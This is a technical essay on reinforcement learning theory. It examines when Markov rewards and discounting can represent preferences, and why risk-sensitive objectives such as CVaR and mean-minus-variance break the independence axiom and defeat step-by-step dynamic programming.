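We can also test the fifth axiom. If she satisfies it, she should be indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 7/12 chance of a can and a 5/12 chance of a can followed by a dead battery. Suppose she is instead indifferent when the chance of a can is 2/3. Then a can followed by a dead battery has a utility of −2, which requires γ(c) to be 1, but her first judgement implied that it was 0.8. No Markov reward on these transitions can then represent her preferences, even if she satisfies the other four axioms.

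Bowling and colleagues automate this with an algorithm that uses only histories made of one transition or the same transition twice in a row. It sorts these histories by preference and finds break-even probabilities by repeatedly adjusting the odds. The discount is then γ(t) = (u(t·t) − r(t))/u(t). If a transition has a utility of 0, repeating it doesn't determine its discount, so we would have to ask about a different continuation.

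### Discounts that vary

Bowling and colleagues build on Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, who asked whether a rational agent must discount at a fixed rate. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level per step but can't climb back up. Walking on the low path forever has a utility of 100. The agent's other utilities are:

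| Starting path | Jump down to the low path at once | Wait one step, then jump down | Never jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |

These numbers don't look irrational, but no fixed discount fits them with one state per path. Waiting one step on the middle path turns a future worth 80 into one worth 70, so with γ = 0.9 the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path it must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, so these rewards favor the middle path, although the agent prefers the high one. Every other fixed discount below 1 also puts the middle path ahead by 10.

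The numbers fit if the discount depends on the state and action. Staying on the high path can have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and staying on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

Pitis derives this kind of discounting from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there. He assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events, and he uses versions of the four axioms plus three more:

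- If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, they are equally good there.
- The agent ranks later policies the same way just before an action as just after it. This is a form of dynamic consistency.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following it forever, as n grows.

To see where the discount comes from, fix a state s and an action a. After the action, the agent ranks policies by their expected utility from the next state, s′. By dynamic consistency, it ranks them the same way before the action. Two utility functions that represent the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The multiplier is the discount Γ(s,a) and the constant is the reward R(s,a), so taking action a and then following policy Π has the utility

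R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·E[U(s′, Π)].

This argument allows Γ to be 1 or more at some steps. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle one, where its best future is worth 80. With a reward of 25 and a "discount" of 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay high satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The rewards would grow without limit if the agent never tripped, but that has probability zero. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by requiring γ(t) to be at most 1.

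A fixed discount is enough if we only care about the best policy. For any fixed γ below 1, Pitis constructs a reward function that keeps the optimal policy and its utility unchanged. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe a simpler reward function for a designer who already knows which action she wants in each state, with +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But these rewards can rank inferior policies in the wrong order. A learning agent may never find the best policy, and the rewards may then lead it to choose the worse of two imperfect ones.

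### Memoryless and additive preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a similar formula by adding only one axiom, memorylessness, to the original four. They consider trajectories, which are sequences of transitions between known states. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in some state, and let L and M be lotteries over what happens from that state on. Memorylessness requires that

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

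The past then can't change which future is better. Pitis's uniqueness argument also applies here and gives u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where m(t) is positive.

Under memorylessness, the past can still change how much the future matters. Suppose a rich starter is worth 3 and a light one 1, while a good dessert is worth 10 and a plain one 8. The rich starter leaves you so full that dessert counts for only a fifth as much. The rich starter with the good dessert is then worth 3 + 2 = 5, and the light starter with the plain dessert is worth 1 + 8 = 9. You satisfy memorylessness because you prefer the good dessert after either starter, but you prefer the second meal even though its starter and dessert are each worth less on their own.

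A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. For any trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, and any lotteries N and K, it requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K

exactly when the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Varying N and K measures how strongly the agent prefers L to M after τ₁, and the axiom requires the preference to be equally strong after τ₂. Every multiplier can then be 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. A designer can still get the effect of discounting by giving the task a chance of ending at each step. With a 10% chance, for instance, the agent receives each later reward with a probability that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step.

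Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider goals for which only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Under an axiom even stronger than additivity, the utility of a trajectory is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the original four axioms, temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1 is equivalent to additivity. They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive. The equivalence fails at zero. If γ(t) = 0, all futures after t are equally good, even those that the agent would otherwise rank differently, which violates memorylessness. Shakerinava and colleagues later amended memorylessness to allow such terminal events. With the original four axioms, the requirements compare as follows:

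| Added requirement | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Memorylessness, amended to allow terminal events | Zero or any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | 1 |
| Pitis's assumptions | Any positive number, if the distant future eventually stops mattering |

Neither the fifth axiom nor the original form of memorylessness implies the other, because each allows something the other rules out. The fifth axiom allows an episode to end, and memorylessness allows the future to matter more after some transitions than after others.

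### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to perform a task but can communicate it only through a Markov reward. The environment and its states are fixed. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. They use two small examples of such tasks, which are inexpressible for different reasons.

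The steady-state example has two states, left and right. Bob starts on the left, and if he takes action 2 there, he never reaches the right. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. A policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same history, so no reward function can give it a lower return.

Alice's preference breaks none of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues explain that it violates their assumption that a preference between policies follows from a preference between the lotteries they produce. It also violates Pitis's axiom that policies with identical behaviour are equally good. A designer who cares what Bob would do on the right presumably thinks he could end up there. If she assigns even a small probability to this, the two lotteries differ and a reward can distinguish them.

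The entailment example is a more serious problem for Markov rewards. In one version, a robot cleans one of two rooms on Monday and one on Tuesday, and the state is the day of the week. The operator wants both rooms clean by the end, so the robot should choose a different room each day.

Markov rewards can't represent this preference. They would have to make room 2 worth more than room 1 on Tuesday if the agent chose room 1 on Monday, and worth less if it chose room 2. But each room's Tuesday reward is the same whichever room the agent chose on Monday. Monday's choice can only multiply the difference between Tuesday's rewards by a number that is zero or positive, which can't reverse the sign of the difference.

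This violates temporal γ-indifference. Deriving the contradiction requires comparing both first actions. Bowling and colleagues consider only one, but the agent might always prefer the second room on Tuesday. The operator's preferences satisfy the other four axioms, since she can give a utility of 1 to any history that leaves both rooms clean and 0 to the others.

Another such task is to keep walking in one direction on a grid, where any direction is acceptable. To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done, so the exact proportions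 are weak evidence about practice.

For a given environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know which environment the agent will be in. Bowling and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring preferences over all histories, including those that the agent's environment never produces.

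### Whose history, and how much of it?

The theorem can apply to a goal held by the agent or by a designer. If the goal is the agent's, the histories consist of the agent's observations and actions, and it can calculate the reward from what it has just observed and done. If the goal is the designer's, the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. The designer can calculate each reward, multiply it by the discounts so far and send the result to the agent, which only has to add up what it receives.

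A reward can therefore be Markov for the designer but not for the agent. Suppose the designer can see which rooms the robot has already cleaned, while the robot sees only the day of the week. On Tuesday, the robot gets 1 for cleaning room 2 in some weeks and 0 in others, depending on what it cleaned on Monday. The reward is correct, but the robot must remember what it cleaned on Monday to know which reward it will get.

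Adding the missing information to the state solves this problem. If Tuesday becomes two states, one for each room that the robot may have cleaned on Monday, a Markov reward can represent the goal. For the operator who counts only the first can from each room, the state can include a record of which rooms have already yielded a can. With ten rooms, this record has 1,024 possible values, far fewer than the number of possible histories.

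Computer scientists have ways to construct such states. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and gives rewards accordingly. In *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), an agent sees an image of itself on a grid. The image shows the item the agent is standing on but not the items it has already visited. The automaton keeps track of the visited items, so the image and the automaton's state together are enough for a Markov reward. The method in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) starts from a logical description of when the agent earns rewards, updates it after every step to reflect what has happened, and attaches the result to the state.

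Pitis gives a way to construct new states that works for any history-dependent preferences over policies. Two histories count as the same new state if they end in the same environment state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. There can be infinitely many new states, even when the environment has only a few states.

### Is the fifth axiom a requirement of rationality?

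The argument for independence was that an agent that violates it may abandon its own plans or pay for something it could have kept for free. No such argument supports temporal γ-indifference. The operator who wants both rooms clean has an ordinary utility function over complete histories. On Tuesday she still wants what she planned on Monday, so there is no change in her preferences for a trader to exploit.

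Ordinary risk aversion can also violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total return. At the start, it prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 16 or nothing, because √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is 2. If it has already collected 9, it prefers the gamble, because √14 is about 3.74 and the gamble's expected utility is 4. The agent obeys independence throughout, but its ranking of futures depends on the return it has already collected.

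Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops a general theory of agents whose preferences can depend on the whole past and still be complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent. For instance, a person's tolerance for risk may depend on her wealth, or her enjoyment of consumption on what she is used to. Haskell derives the smallest addition to the state that makes step-by-step evaluation possible. Like Pitis, he merges histories that end in the same physical state, but he requires them to be equally good under every future plan and to stay equivalent after every further step. The theory covers a fixed number of periods and doesn't assume expected utility.

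Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by pointing out that, in a Markov environment, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They think it reasonable that the state should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But a state can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, the day of the week is enough to predict what will happen if the robot cleans room 2 on Tuesday, but not to tell whether the operator wants that.

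Pitis gives more practical reasons. He suggests we can treat independence from history as a constraint on agent design, since many reinforcement learning agents choose actions from the current state alone. He also argues that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, we could infer little about future behaviour from past experience, and learning would be impossible. These are good reasons to build agents this way, but they don't show that a person whose goal depends on the past is irrational.

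How the fifth axiom restricts goals also depends on the choice of state. If the state is the entire history, no state recurs, so the reward for each transition can be the change in utility, r(t; h). Every goal that satisfies the original four axioms then has a Markov reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, so anyone who writes one down should ask whether that is appropriate. For the fifth axiom, the designer has to check whether the state records everything about the past that the goal depends on, and whether the agent can learn with a state that large.

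## Which risk-sensitive objectives break the independence axiom?

A risk-averse objective may or may not satisfy independence. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total return is risk-averse and satisfies the axiom. Ranking policies only by their worst possible return is also risk-averse, but it violates independence, and no utility function has an expected value that reproduces this ranking.

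A risk functional assigns a number to every distribution of the return G, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest number. The resulting ranking of distributions is therefore complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence if it matches the ranking by E[f(G)] for some fixed function f. If no such f exists and the ranking is continuous, it violates independence, because by the expected utility theorem every continuous ranking that satisfies the axiom has such an f. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, rely on this step to work out which objectives allow step-by-step planning.

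The functional doesn't have to be an expected value. For example, the logarithm of an expected value ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected value.

### Objectives that pass the test

The simplest risk-sensitive objective is E[u(G)] with a concave u, such as the square root. The designer can make u as steep as she likes at low returns, so there is no limit to how risk-averse the agent can be.

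Exponential utility has the formula

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)].

The result is a certainty equivalent, meaning the guaranteed return that the agent finds as good as the lottery. The agent is risk-averse if λ is negative and risk-seeking if it is positive. For negative λ, the certainty equivalent ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected value of −exp(λG), so exponential utility satisfies the independence axiom. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) introduces exponential utility as one of the choices of f that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

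If G is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(λG)] = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and the exponential utility is μ + λσ²/2. Marthe and colleagues print μ + λσ², without the ½. A designer who used their formula to subtract the full variance would set λ to −1 and subtract only half of it.

Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give an example of how cautious an agent with this objective can be. At each step, the agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk for a reward of 1. Each risk has a 1% chance of trapping it forever in a state that gives −10 per step, or −100 in total with their discount factor of 0.9. Always taking the risk has a higher mean return (0.917) than always playing safe (0). But with λ = −1/9, even taking the risk once and playing safe from then on has a certainty equivalent of −47.59. The agent therefore always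 plays safe, and its preferences still satisfy independence.

The probability of beating a fixed target g also satisfies the axiom, because it is the expected value of a function that equals 1 when G is above g and 0 otherwise. It suits tasks with a pass mark, but it can encourage very risky gambles. With a target of 5, the agent would turn down a guaranteed 4 for a gamble with a 10% chance of 6 and a 90% chance of losing 1,000. For tasks where the agent should hit a target exactly, such as a chosen score in the video game Pong, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proposes maximizing the expected value of −|G − g|, which also satisfies the axiom.

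### Fixed and moving reference points

Several popular objectives that fail look very similar to ones that pass. The difference is that they measure returns against a reference point that depends on the lottery itself:

| Fixed reference point g: keeps independence | Reference point taken from the lottery: breaks it |
|---|---|
| The probability that G exceeds g | The level that G exceeds with a fixed probability (a quantile) |
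| The average squared distance of G from g | The average squared distance of G from its own mean (the variance) |
| The average amount by which G falls short of g | The average return below a quantile (CVaR) |

Mixing a lottery with another changes its mean and quantiles, so the agent judges the same outcomes by a different standard.

### Quantiles and CVaR

The τ-quantile of the return, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest number t such that a return of t or less has probability at least τ. It is easy to explain, since at τ = 0.05 the return is at least this high in 95% of cases. But it doesn't measure how bad the other 5% are. If the worst outcome has a 4% chance, the 5% quantile is the same whether that outcome is a loss of $10 or $10 million.

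CVaR, the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases, is the usual remedy:

CVaR = (1/τ) ∫ q(t) dt, for t from 0 to τ,

where q(t) is the t-quantile. Banks call it expected shortfall. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules in order to capture tail risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own models has to calculate the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The same rules still require value-at-risk for the risk that a borrower defaults.

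Neither measure satisfies independence. Let A pay 3 for certain, let B pay 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let C pay 100 for certain:

| Lottery | Possible returns | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 3 (50%), 100 (50%) | 3 |
| Half B, half C | 0 (25%), 10 (25%), 100 (50%) | 5 |

A scores 3 and B scores 0, but after we mix each with C, A's mixture still scores 3 and B's scores 5. B's score rises because its worst half contains only the 0 on its own, but also includes the 10 once C fills the best half of the mixture. The 50% quantile also reverses the ranking, since it is 3 for A and 0 for B before mixing, and 3 for A's mixture and 10 for B's after. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* has a similar example, in which a certain 0 beats an even chance of −1 or 2 until we mix both with a certain 2.

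As τ shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes the worst case as arguably the most risk-averse measure. The worst-case objective violates the independence axiom by turning some preferences into ties, though it never reverses them. A guaranteed return of 3 beats a guaranteed return of 1, but if we mix each with a guaranteed return of 0, both mixtures have a worst return of 0 and tie.

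### Mean minus variance

Another common objective is E[G] − c·Var(G), where the designer chooses the penalty c. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that it appeals to manufacturing engineers because they already think in terms of process variability and want a single, interpretable risk parameter. Unlike CVaR, which covers only the bad tail, variance covers the whole spread of results.

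Take c = 2. Let A pay 0 for certain, let B pay 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0, and let C pay 1 for certain:

| Lottery | Chance of 1 | Mean | Variance | Mean − 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.125 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half B, half C | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.156 |

The agent prefers A to B, but mixing both with C reverses its preference. Even the initial preference for A is hard to defend, because B never gives less reward than A and sometimes gives more. The agent rejects B because the chance of a higher reward makes its results more variable.

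A smaller penalty coefficient c doesn't fix this. A free chance p of winning x has a negative score whenever c(1−p)x is more than 1, so for any positive c, the agent will refuse a free chance at a large enough prize. With c = 0.01, it would refuse a free 1% chance of winning 1,000.

If all the returns have normal distributions, mean minus c times the variance equals the exponential utility with λ = −2c. This doesn't make it satisfy the independence axiom, because the axiom is about mixtures, and a mixture of two different normal distributions isn't normal.

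### Distorted means and prospect theory

CVaR puts all its weight on the worst cases and none on the rest. A distorted mean lets the designer spread the weight as she likes:

∫ β′(t) q(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1,

where β rises from 0 to 1 and its slope β′(t) is the weight on the t-quantile. If β(t) = t, this is the ordinary mean. If β(t) = min(t/τ, 1), it is CVaR. Distorted means are the objectives of Yaari's dual theory, and the ordinary mean is the only one that keeps independence.

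One useful member of the family is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. Pure CVaR at the 5% level gives the same score to two plans with the same worst 5% of returns, even if one usually returns 10 and the other 1,000. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that such ties leave a learning agent with no signal about which action to take, and that putting a little weight on the mean fixes this.

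A risk-sensitive objective can also put its weight on the best cases. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* defines an optimistic CVaR, the average return in the best fraction of cases, for scientific discovery problems. It compares this to the optimism in AlphaTensor, a program that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. Such a search can throw away its bad results, so only the best ones matter.

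Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, is a model of how people choose. It treats returns as gains or losses from a reference point and distorts the probabilities of each separately. With the reference point at 0, the formula is

∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(G) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(G) > z)) dz, for z from 0 to infinity.

Here u⁺ is the value of a gain, u⁻ is the pain of a loss, and w⁺ and w⁻ distort the probabilities. The theory is useful when an agent has to predict people or choose as they would. People usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so the model makes u⁻ steeper than u⁺. This is compatible with independence, because if w⁺ and w⁻ left probabilities unchanged, the formula would be the expected value of u⁺(G) − u⁻(G), which satisfies the axiom.

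The distorted probabilities break the axiom. With the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated, an 80% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.61, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26. Their value function makes 4,000 about 1.29 times as good as 3,000. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 0.61 × 1.29 = 0.78 times as much as a certain 3,000, so the certain 3,000 is the better option. But a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth more than a 25% chance of 3,000, by 0.34 to 0.29. Most people made these same choices in the common ratio experiment.

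### The case for breaking the axiom

Regulation is the most concrete reason to care about CVaR, though a capital rule does not require a bank to maximise it. The rule makes the bank hold more capital when its expected shortfall is higher, and capital costs money. If this cost is proportional to expected shortfall, a bank that maximises expected profit after the cost ranks its trading strategies by a combination of mean and CVaR. Its ranking of gross profits therefore violates independence, even though it maximises expected net profit. The rule also has limited direct reach. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of internal models, on a limited number of trading desks, even after a planned reform.

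A designer may also not know her utility function. To write one down, she has to say how good each return is compared with the others, and she may not know before training what returns to expect. If she instead maximizes the average return over the worst 5% of cases, she only has to choose the percentage, and the objective makes sense whatever the returns turn out to be.

Like every objective in Yaari's theory, CVaR keeps the same ranking if the designer rescales all returns or adds a constant to them. With exponential utility, a designer who multiplied all rewards by ten would have to divide λ by ten to keep the same ranking.

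Marthe and colleagues show that only linear and exponential utilities give a ranking that stays the same when we add a constant to every return. Rescaling the returns can change the exponential ranking, which leaves only linear utilities, and these are risk-neutral. A designer who wants a risk-averse ranking that stays the same under both changes therefore has to give up independence.

*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites human preferences, including the Allais paradox, as a further motive for risk-sensitive RL. But an objective can break the independence axiom without matching the choices people usually make in the paradox. At levels up to 89%, CVaR ranks a certain $1 million above the gamble in the first Allais choice, but ties the two options in the second at zero. At higher levels,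 it never strictly favours both usual choices. An objective that gives the mean a weight of 0.3 and CVaR at 5% a weight of 0.7 does favour both. In millions of dollars, the usual choice scores 1 against 0.977 in the first pair and 0.15 against 0.033 in the second.

### Can a steeper utility function do the same work?

A defender of expected utility can reply that a designer who fears bad outcomes should give them very low utilities. This reply is convincing for tail losses. CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail, so at the 5% level it treats a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 500 as equally bad. An exponential utility with λ = −0.01 gives the two gambles certainty equivalents of about −8 and −91, so it treats the second as much worse. A designer worried about catastrophes has good reason to prefer the exponential utility, which also satisfies the independence axiom.

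The reply goes further than this, because in any single problem a fixed utility function can replace CVaR exactly. Wang and colleagues use the formula

CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/τ)·E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

Suppose a search over all policies and all values of b reaches its maximum at b*. Any policy that maximises the expected value of min(G − b*, 0) then also has the highest possible CVaR. This objective is an ordinary expected utility, with a utility function that is flat above b* and falls by 1 for each unit of return below b*.

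However, b* can change from one problem to the next. In the choice between A, which pays 3, and B, which pays 0 or 10, b* is 3. After we mix both with C, which pays 100, any b* from 10 to 100 works. The table shows the expected utilities with the kink held at 3 and at 10:

| Position of the kink | A | B | Half A, half C | Half B, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 10 | −7 | −5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

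The agent prefers A in both problems when the kink is at 3, and B in both when the kink is at 10. Matching CVaR's choices requires a different kink in each problem, so no single utility function can match them.

The same approach changes the mean-minus-variance objective. Wang and colleagues replace CVaR's kinked function with t − ct², where t = G − b, but hold it constant above t = 1/(2c), where the parabola would otherwise turn downwards. The result equals mean minus c times the variance only if no return is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. With c = 2, that limit is 0.25, but the prize in the free chance of winning 1 is 0.75 above the mean. The modified objective is better in this case because it gives the lottery a score of about 0.04 instead of −0.125, so the agent accepts it.

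Whether the moving kink is a fault depends on why the designer chose CVaR. If she dislikes low returns, it is hard to see why a return of 0 should matter less because a return of 100 was also possible, and a fixed kink would suit her better. If she chose CVaR because she doesn't know the range of returns in advance, she can't decide where to put a fixed kink. A bank that has to report expected shortfall needs that number for every portfolio it holds, and no single utility function of profit can give it for all of them.

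## Why does step-by-step planning depend on independence?

A designer who decides to maximise CVaR still has to find a policy that does so. The usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task. It picks the best action in each state where one step remains, records what that action is worth, and uses the recorded values to pick the actions one step earlier. For the mean of an undiscounted return, it solves the Bellman equation

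Q(x, a) = E[R(x, a)] + Σ p(x′ | x, a) · max Q(x′, a′).

Here R(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, p gives the probability of each next state x′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps there are more than 10⁹⁵ deterministic policies, but solving the equation takes only 600 values because whole policies are never compared. The action chosen for a late state is never revised, so it has to be right whatever else could have happened on the way to that state.

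### A plan that backward planning misses

The earlier example of CVaR reversing a preference becomes a decision tree if we let the agent choose. A fair coin toss either gives the agent 100 or leads to a choice between a certain 3 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent's objective is to maximise CVaR at 50%, the average return in the worst half of cases.

| Option | CVaR at the start, as a plan | CVaR at the choice |
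|---|---|---|
| Take the 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the gamble | 5 | 0 |

Dynamic programming evaluates the choice first, where it compares 3 with 0, keeps the 3 and discards the gamble. When it gets back to the coin toss, the only plan left scores 3, so it never finds the plan that scores 5. Finding that plan by brute force doesn't help an agent that recalculates CVaR when it reaches the choice, because it will then take the 3.

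### What exact planning requires

Marthe and colleagues asked which risk functionals dynamic programming can maximise exactly in every undiscounted problem with finitely many steps. In their idealised algorithm, each state stores the full probability distribution of the return that follows, rather than just one number. The algorithm still has to use the risk functional to choose one action per state and discard the return distributions of the other actions.

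The distribution form of the Bellman equation does two things to the stored distributions. It mixes those of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and it shifts the result by the reward. Each operation forces a property on the functional:

- Independence, from the mixing. If A is at least as good as B, then pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C.
- Translation, from the shift. If A is at least as good as B, then A with a constant c added to every return is at least as good as B with c added.

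The proof for each property uses a small decision tree. If a functional violates independence for some A, B and C, we build a tree in which chance leads either to C or to a choice between A and B. Backward planning keeps A at that choice, but the best plan for the whole tree includes B. The CVaR tree is an example.

To test translation, we put a certain reward c before the choice. An agent with square-root utility prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 16 or nothing, but prefers the gamble once it has collected 9. When c is 9, backward planning still compares the options as if the agent had nothing, so it takes the 5 even though the gamble has the higher expected utility. This agent satisfies the independence axiom, so independence, though necessary for exact planning, is not sufficient.

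Marthe and colleagues state the independence property for strict preferences, but their proof supports only the weaker version above, in which mixing may turn a preference into a tie. The difference matters when the objective is the worst possible return. Mixing can then turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it, and backward planning can still maximise the objective.

Marthe and colleagues' main theorem, however, requires continuity, meaning that moving a little probability a short distance changes the value only a little. The worst case is not continuous, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster changes it completely. The only functionals left are then the mean and the exponential utilities, along with anything that ranks distributions in the same order.

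The first half of the proof is the expected utility theorem, by which the functional must rank distributions by E[f(G)] for some function f of the return G. (The weaker property is enough for Herstein and Milnor's version of the theorem.) The second half uses translation to find f. Take an even gamble between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the guaranteed return that is exactly as good. Adding x to every return must preserve the tie, so for all x and h

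½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating once with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives φ′(0) = ½. Differentiating again gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every level of return. Economists use its negative, −f″/f′, to measure risk aversion. If the ratio is zero, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean return. Otherwise, f is an exponential.

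The theorem concerns methods that must work in every problem. Backward planning can still maximise CVaR in particular problems, such as when nothing random happens before the last choice. It can also evaluate many more objectives than it can maximise. For a fixed policy, we can compute the variance of the return step by step by storing the mean and mean square of the return for each state, since E[(R + G)²] = E[R²] + 2E[R]E[G] + E[G²] when the reward R and the later return G are independent. But the action that maximises mean minus variance at a late state may not belong to the plan that maximises it from the start, because mixing can reverse this objective's rankings too.

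### The exponential Bellman equation and discounting

Howard and Matheson published the recursion for exponential utility in 1972. Writing U for the exponential utility with parameter λ, it is

Q(x, a) = U(R(x, a)) + (1/λ) log Σ p(x′ | x, a) · exp(λ · max Q(x′, a′)).

Step-by-step planning works with an exponential utility because exp(λ(r + G)) = exp(λr) · exp(λG). The reward r that the agent has already collected multiplies the score of every option by the same positive number, so it can't change which option is best.

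In the decision tree with λ = −0.2, the gamble is worth 2.83 at the choice, so the agent takes the 3. From the start, the plan to take the 3 is worth 6.47 and the plan to gamble 6.30. With λ = −0.1, the agent is less cautious and prefers the gamble both at the start and at the choice. The level of caution affects which option the agent prefers, but its preference at the start always matches its preference at the choice.

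Discounting breaks this agreement. The Bellman equation now multiplies the later return by γ before adding the reward, so the ranking has to survive rescaling as well as shifting, which leaves only the mean. An agent that applies exponential utility to its discounted return treats a risk h steps away as if its parameter were γʰλ, so it is less cautious about distant risks. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make it more cautious.)

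With λ = −0.2 and γ = 0.9, an agent takes the 3 if it faces the choice now. If the same choice is two steps away, the effective parameter is −0.162 and the gamble is worth 3.16, so the best plan is to gamble. Dynamic programming can still find this plan if it uses a different λ at each step, a method that Chung and Sobel published in 1987. The policy is then no longer stationary, so the agent has to know the time as well as the state.

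### When the model is uncertain

A designer who does not know the transition probabilities can put a probability distribution over possible models, calculate a policy's mean return in each, and apply a risk functional to the resulting distribution of mean returns. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) worked out which of these functionals satisfy a Bellman equation in discounted problems. They assume that the functional depends only on the distribution and never falls when every outcome improves.

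Very few ways of combining a policy's values across possible models allow step-by-step planning. If the true model is fixed but unknown, only taking the worst case or the best case works. If a new model is drawn at every step, taking the mean also works.

The average value over models does not satisfy the Bellman equation for the average model, because the agent learns about the model as the process runs. In the paper's example, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the average value over all models is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. Substituting this value and the average X of ½ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives about 1.347, not 1.386. The equation uses ½ at every step, but a process that has continued once probably has a high X, and its average chance of continuing again is 2/3. For the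 equation to hold, the state would have to include what the agent has learned about X.

The other functionals fail for algebraic reasons. Discounting requires that halving every return also halves the value, which rules out exponential utility. For a transition to either of two uncertain states, the value of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their values, which rules out CVaR. For example, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a CVaR of 0 at the 50% level, but the total from two independent coins has a CVaR of 0.5.

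These restrictions help explain why planning for the worst model has become so common. This approach is often too cautious. But Benyamine and colleagues list it as solvable in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed and the set of models has a suitable structure, whereas maximising a quantile across models is NP-hard. Their theorem covers only methods that use the original states.

### Adding past reward to the state

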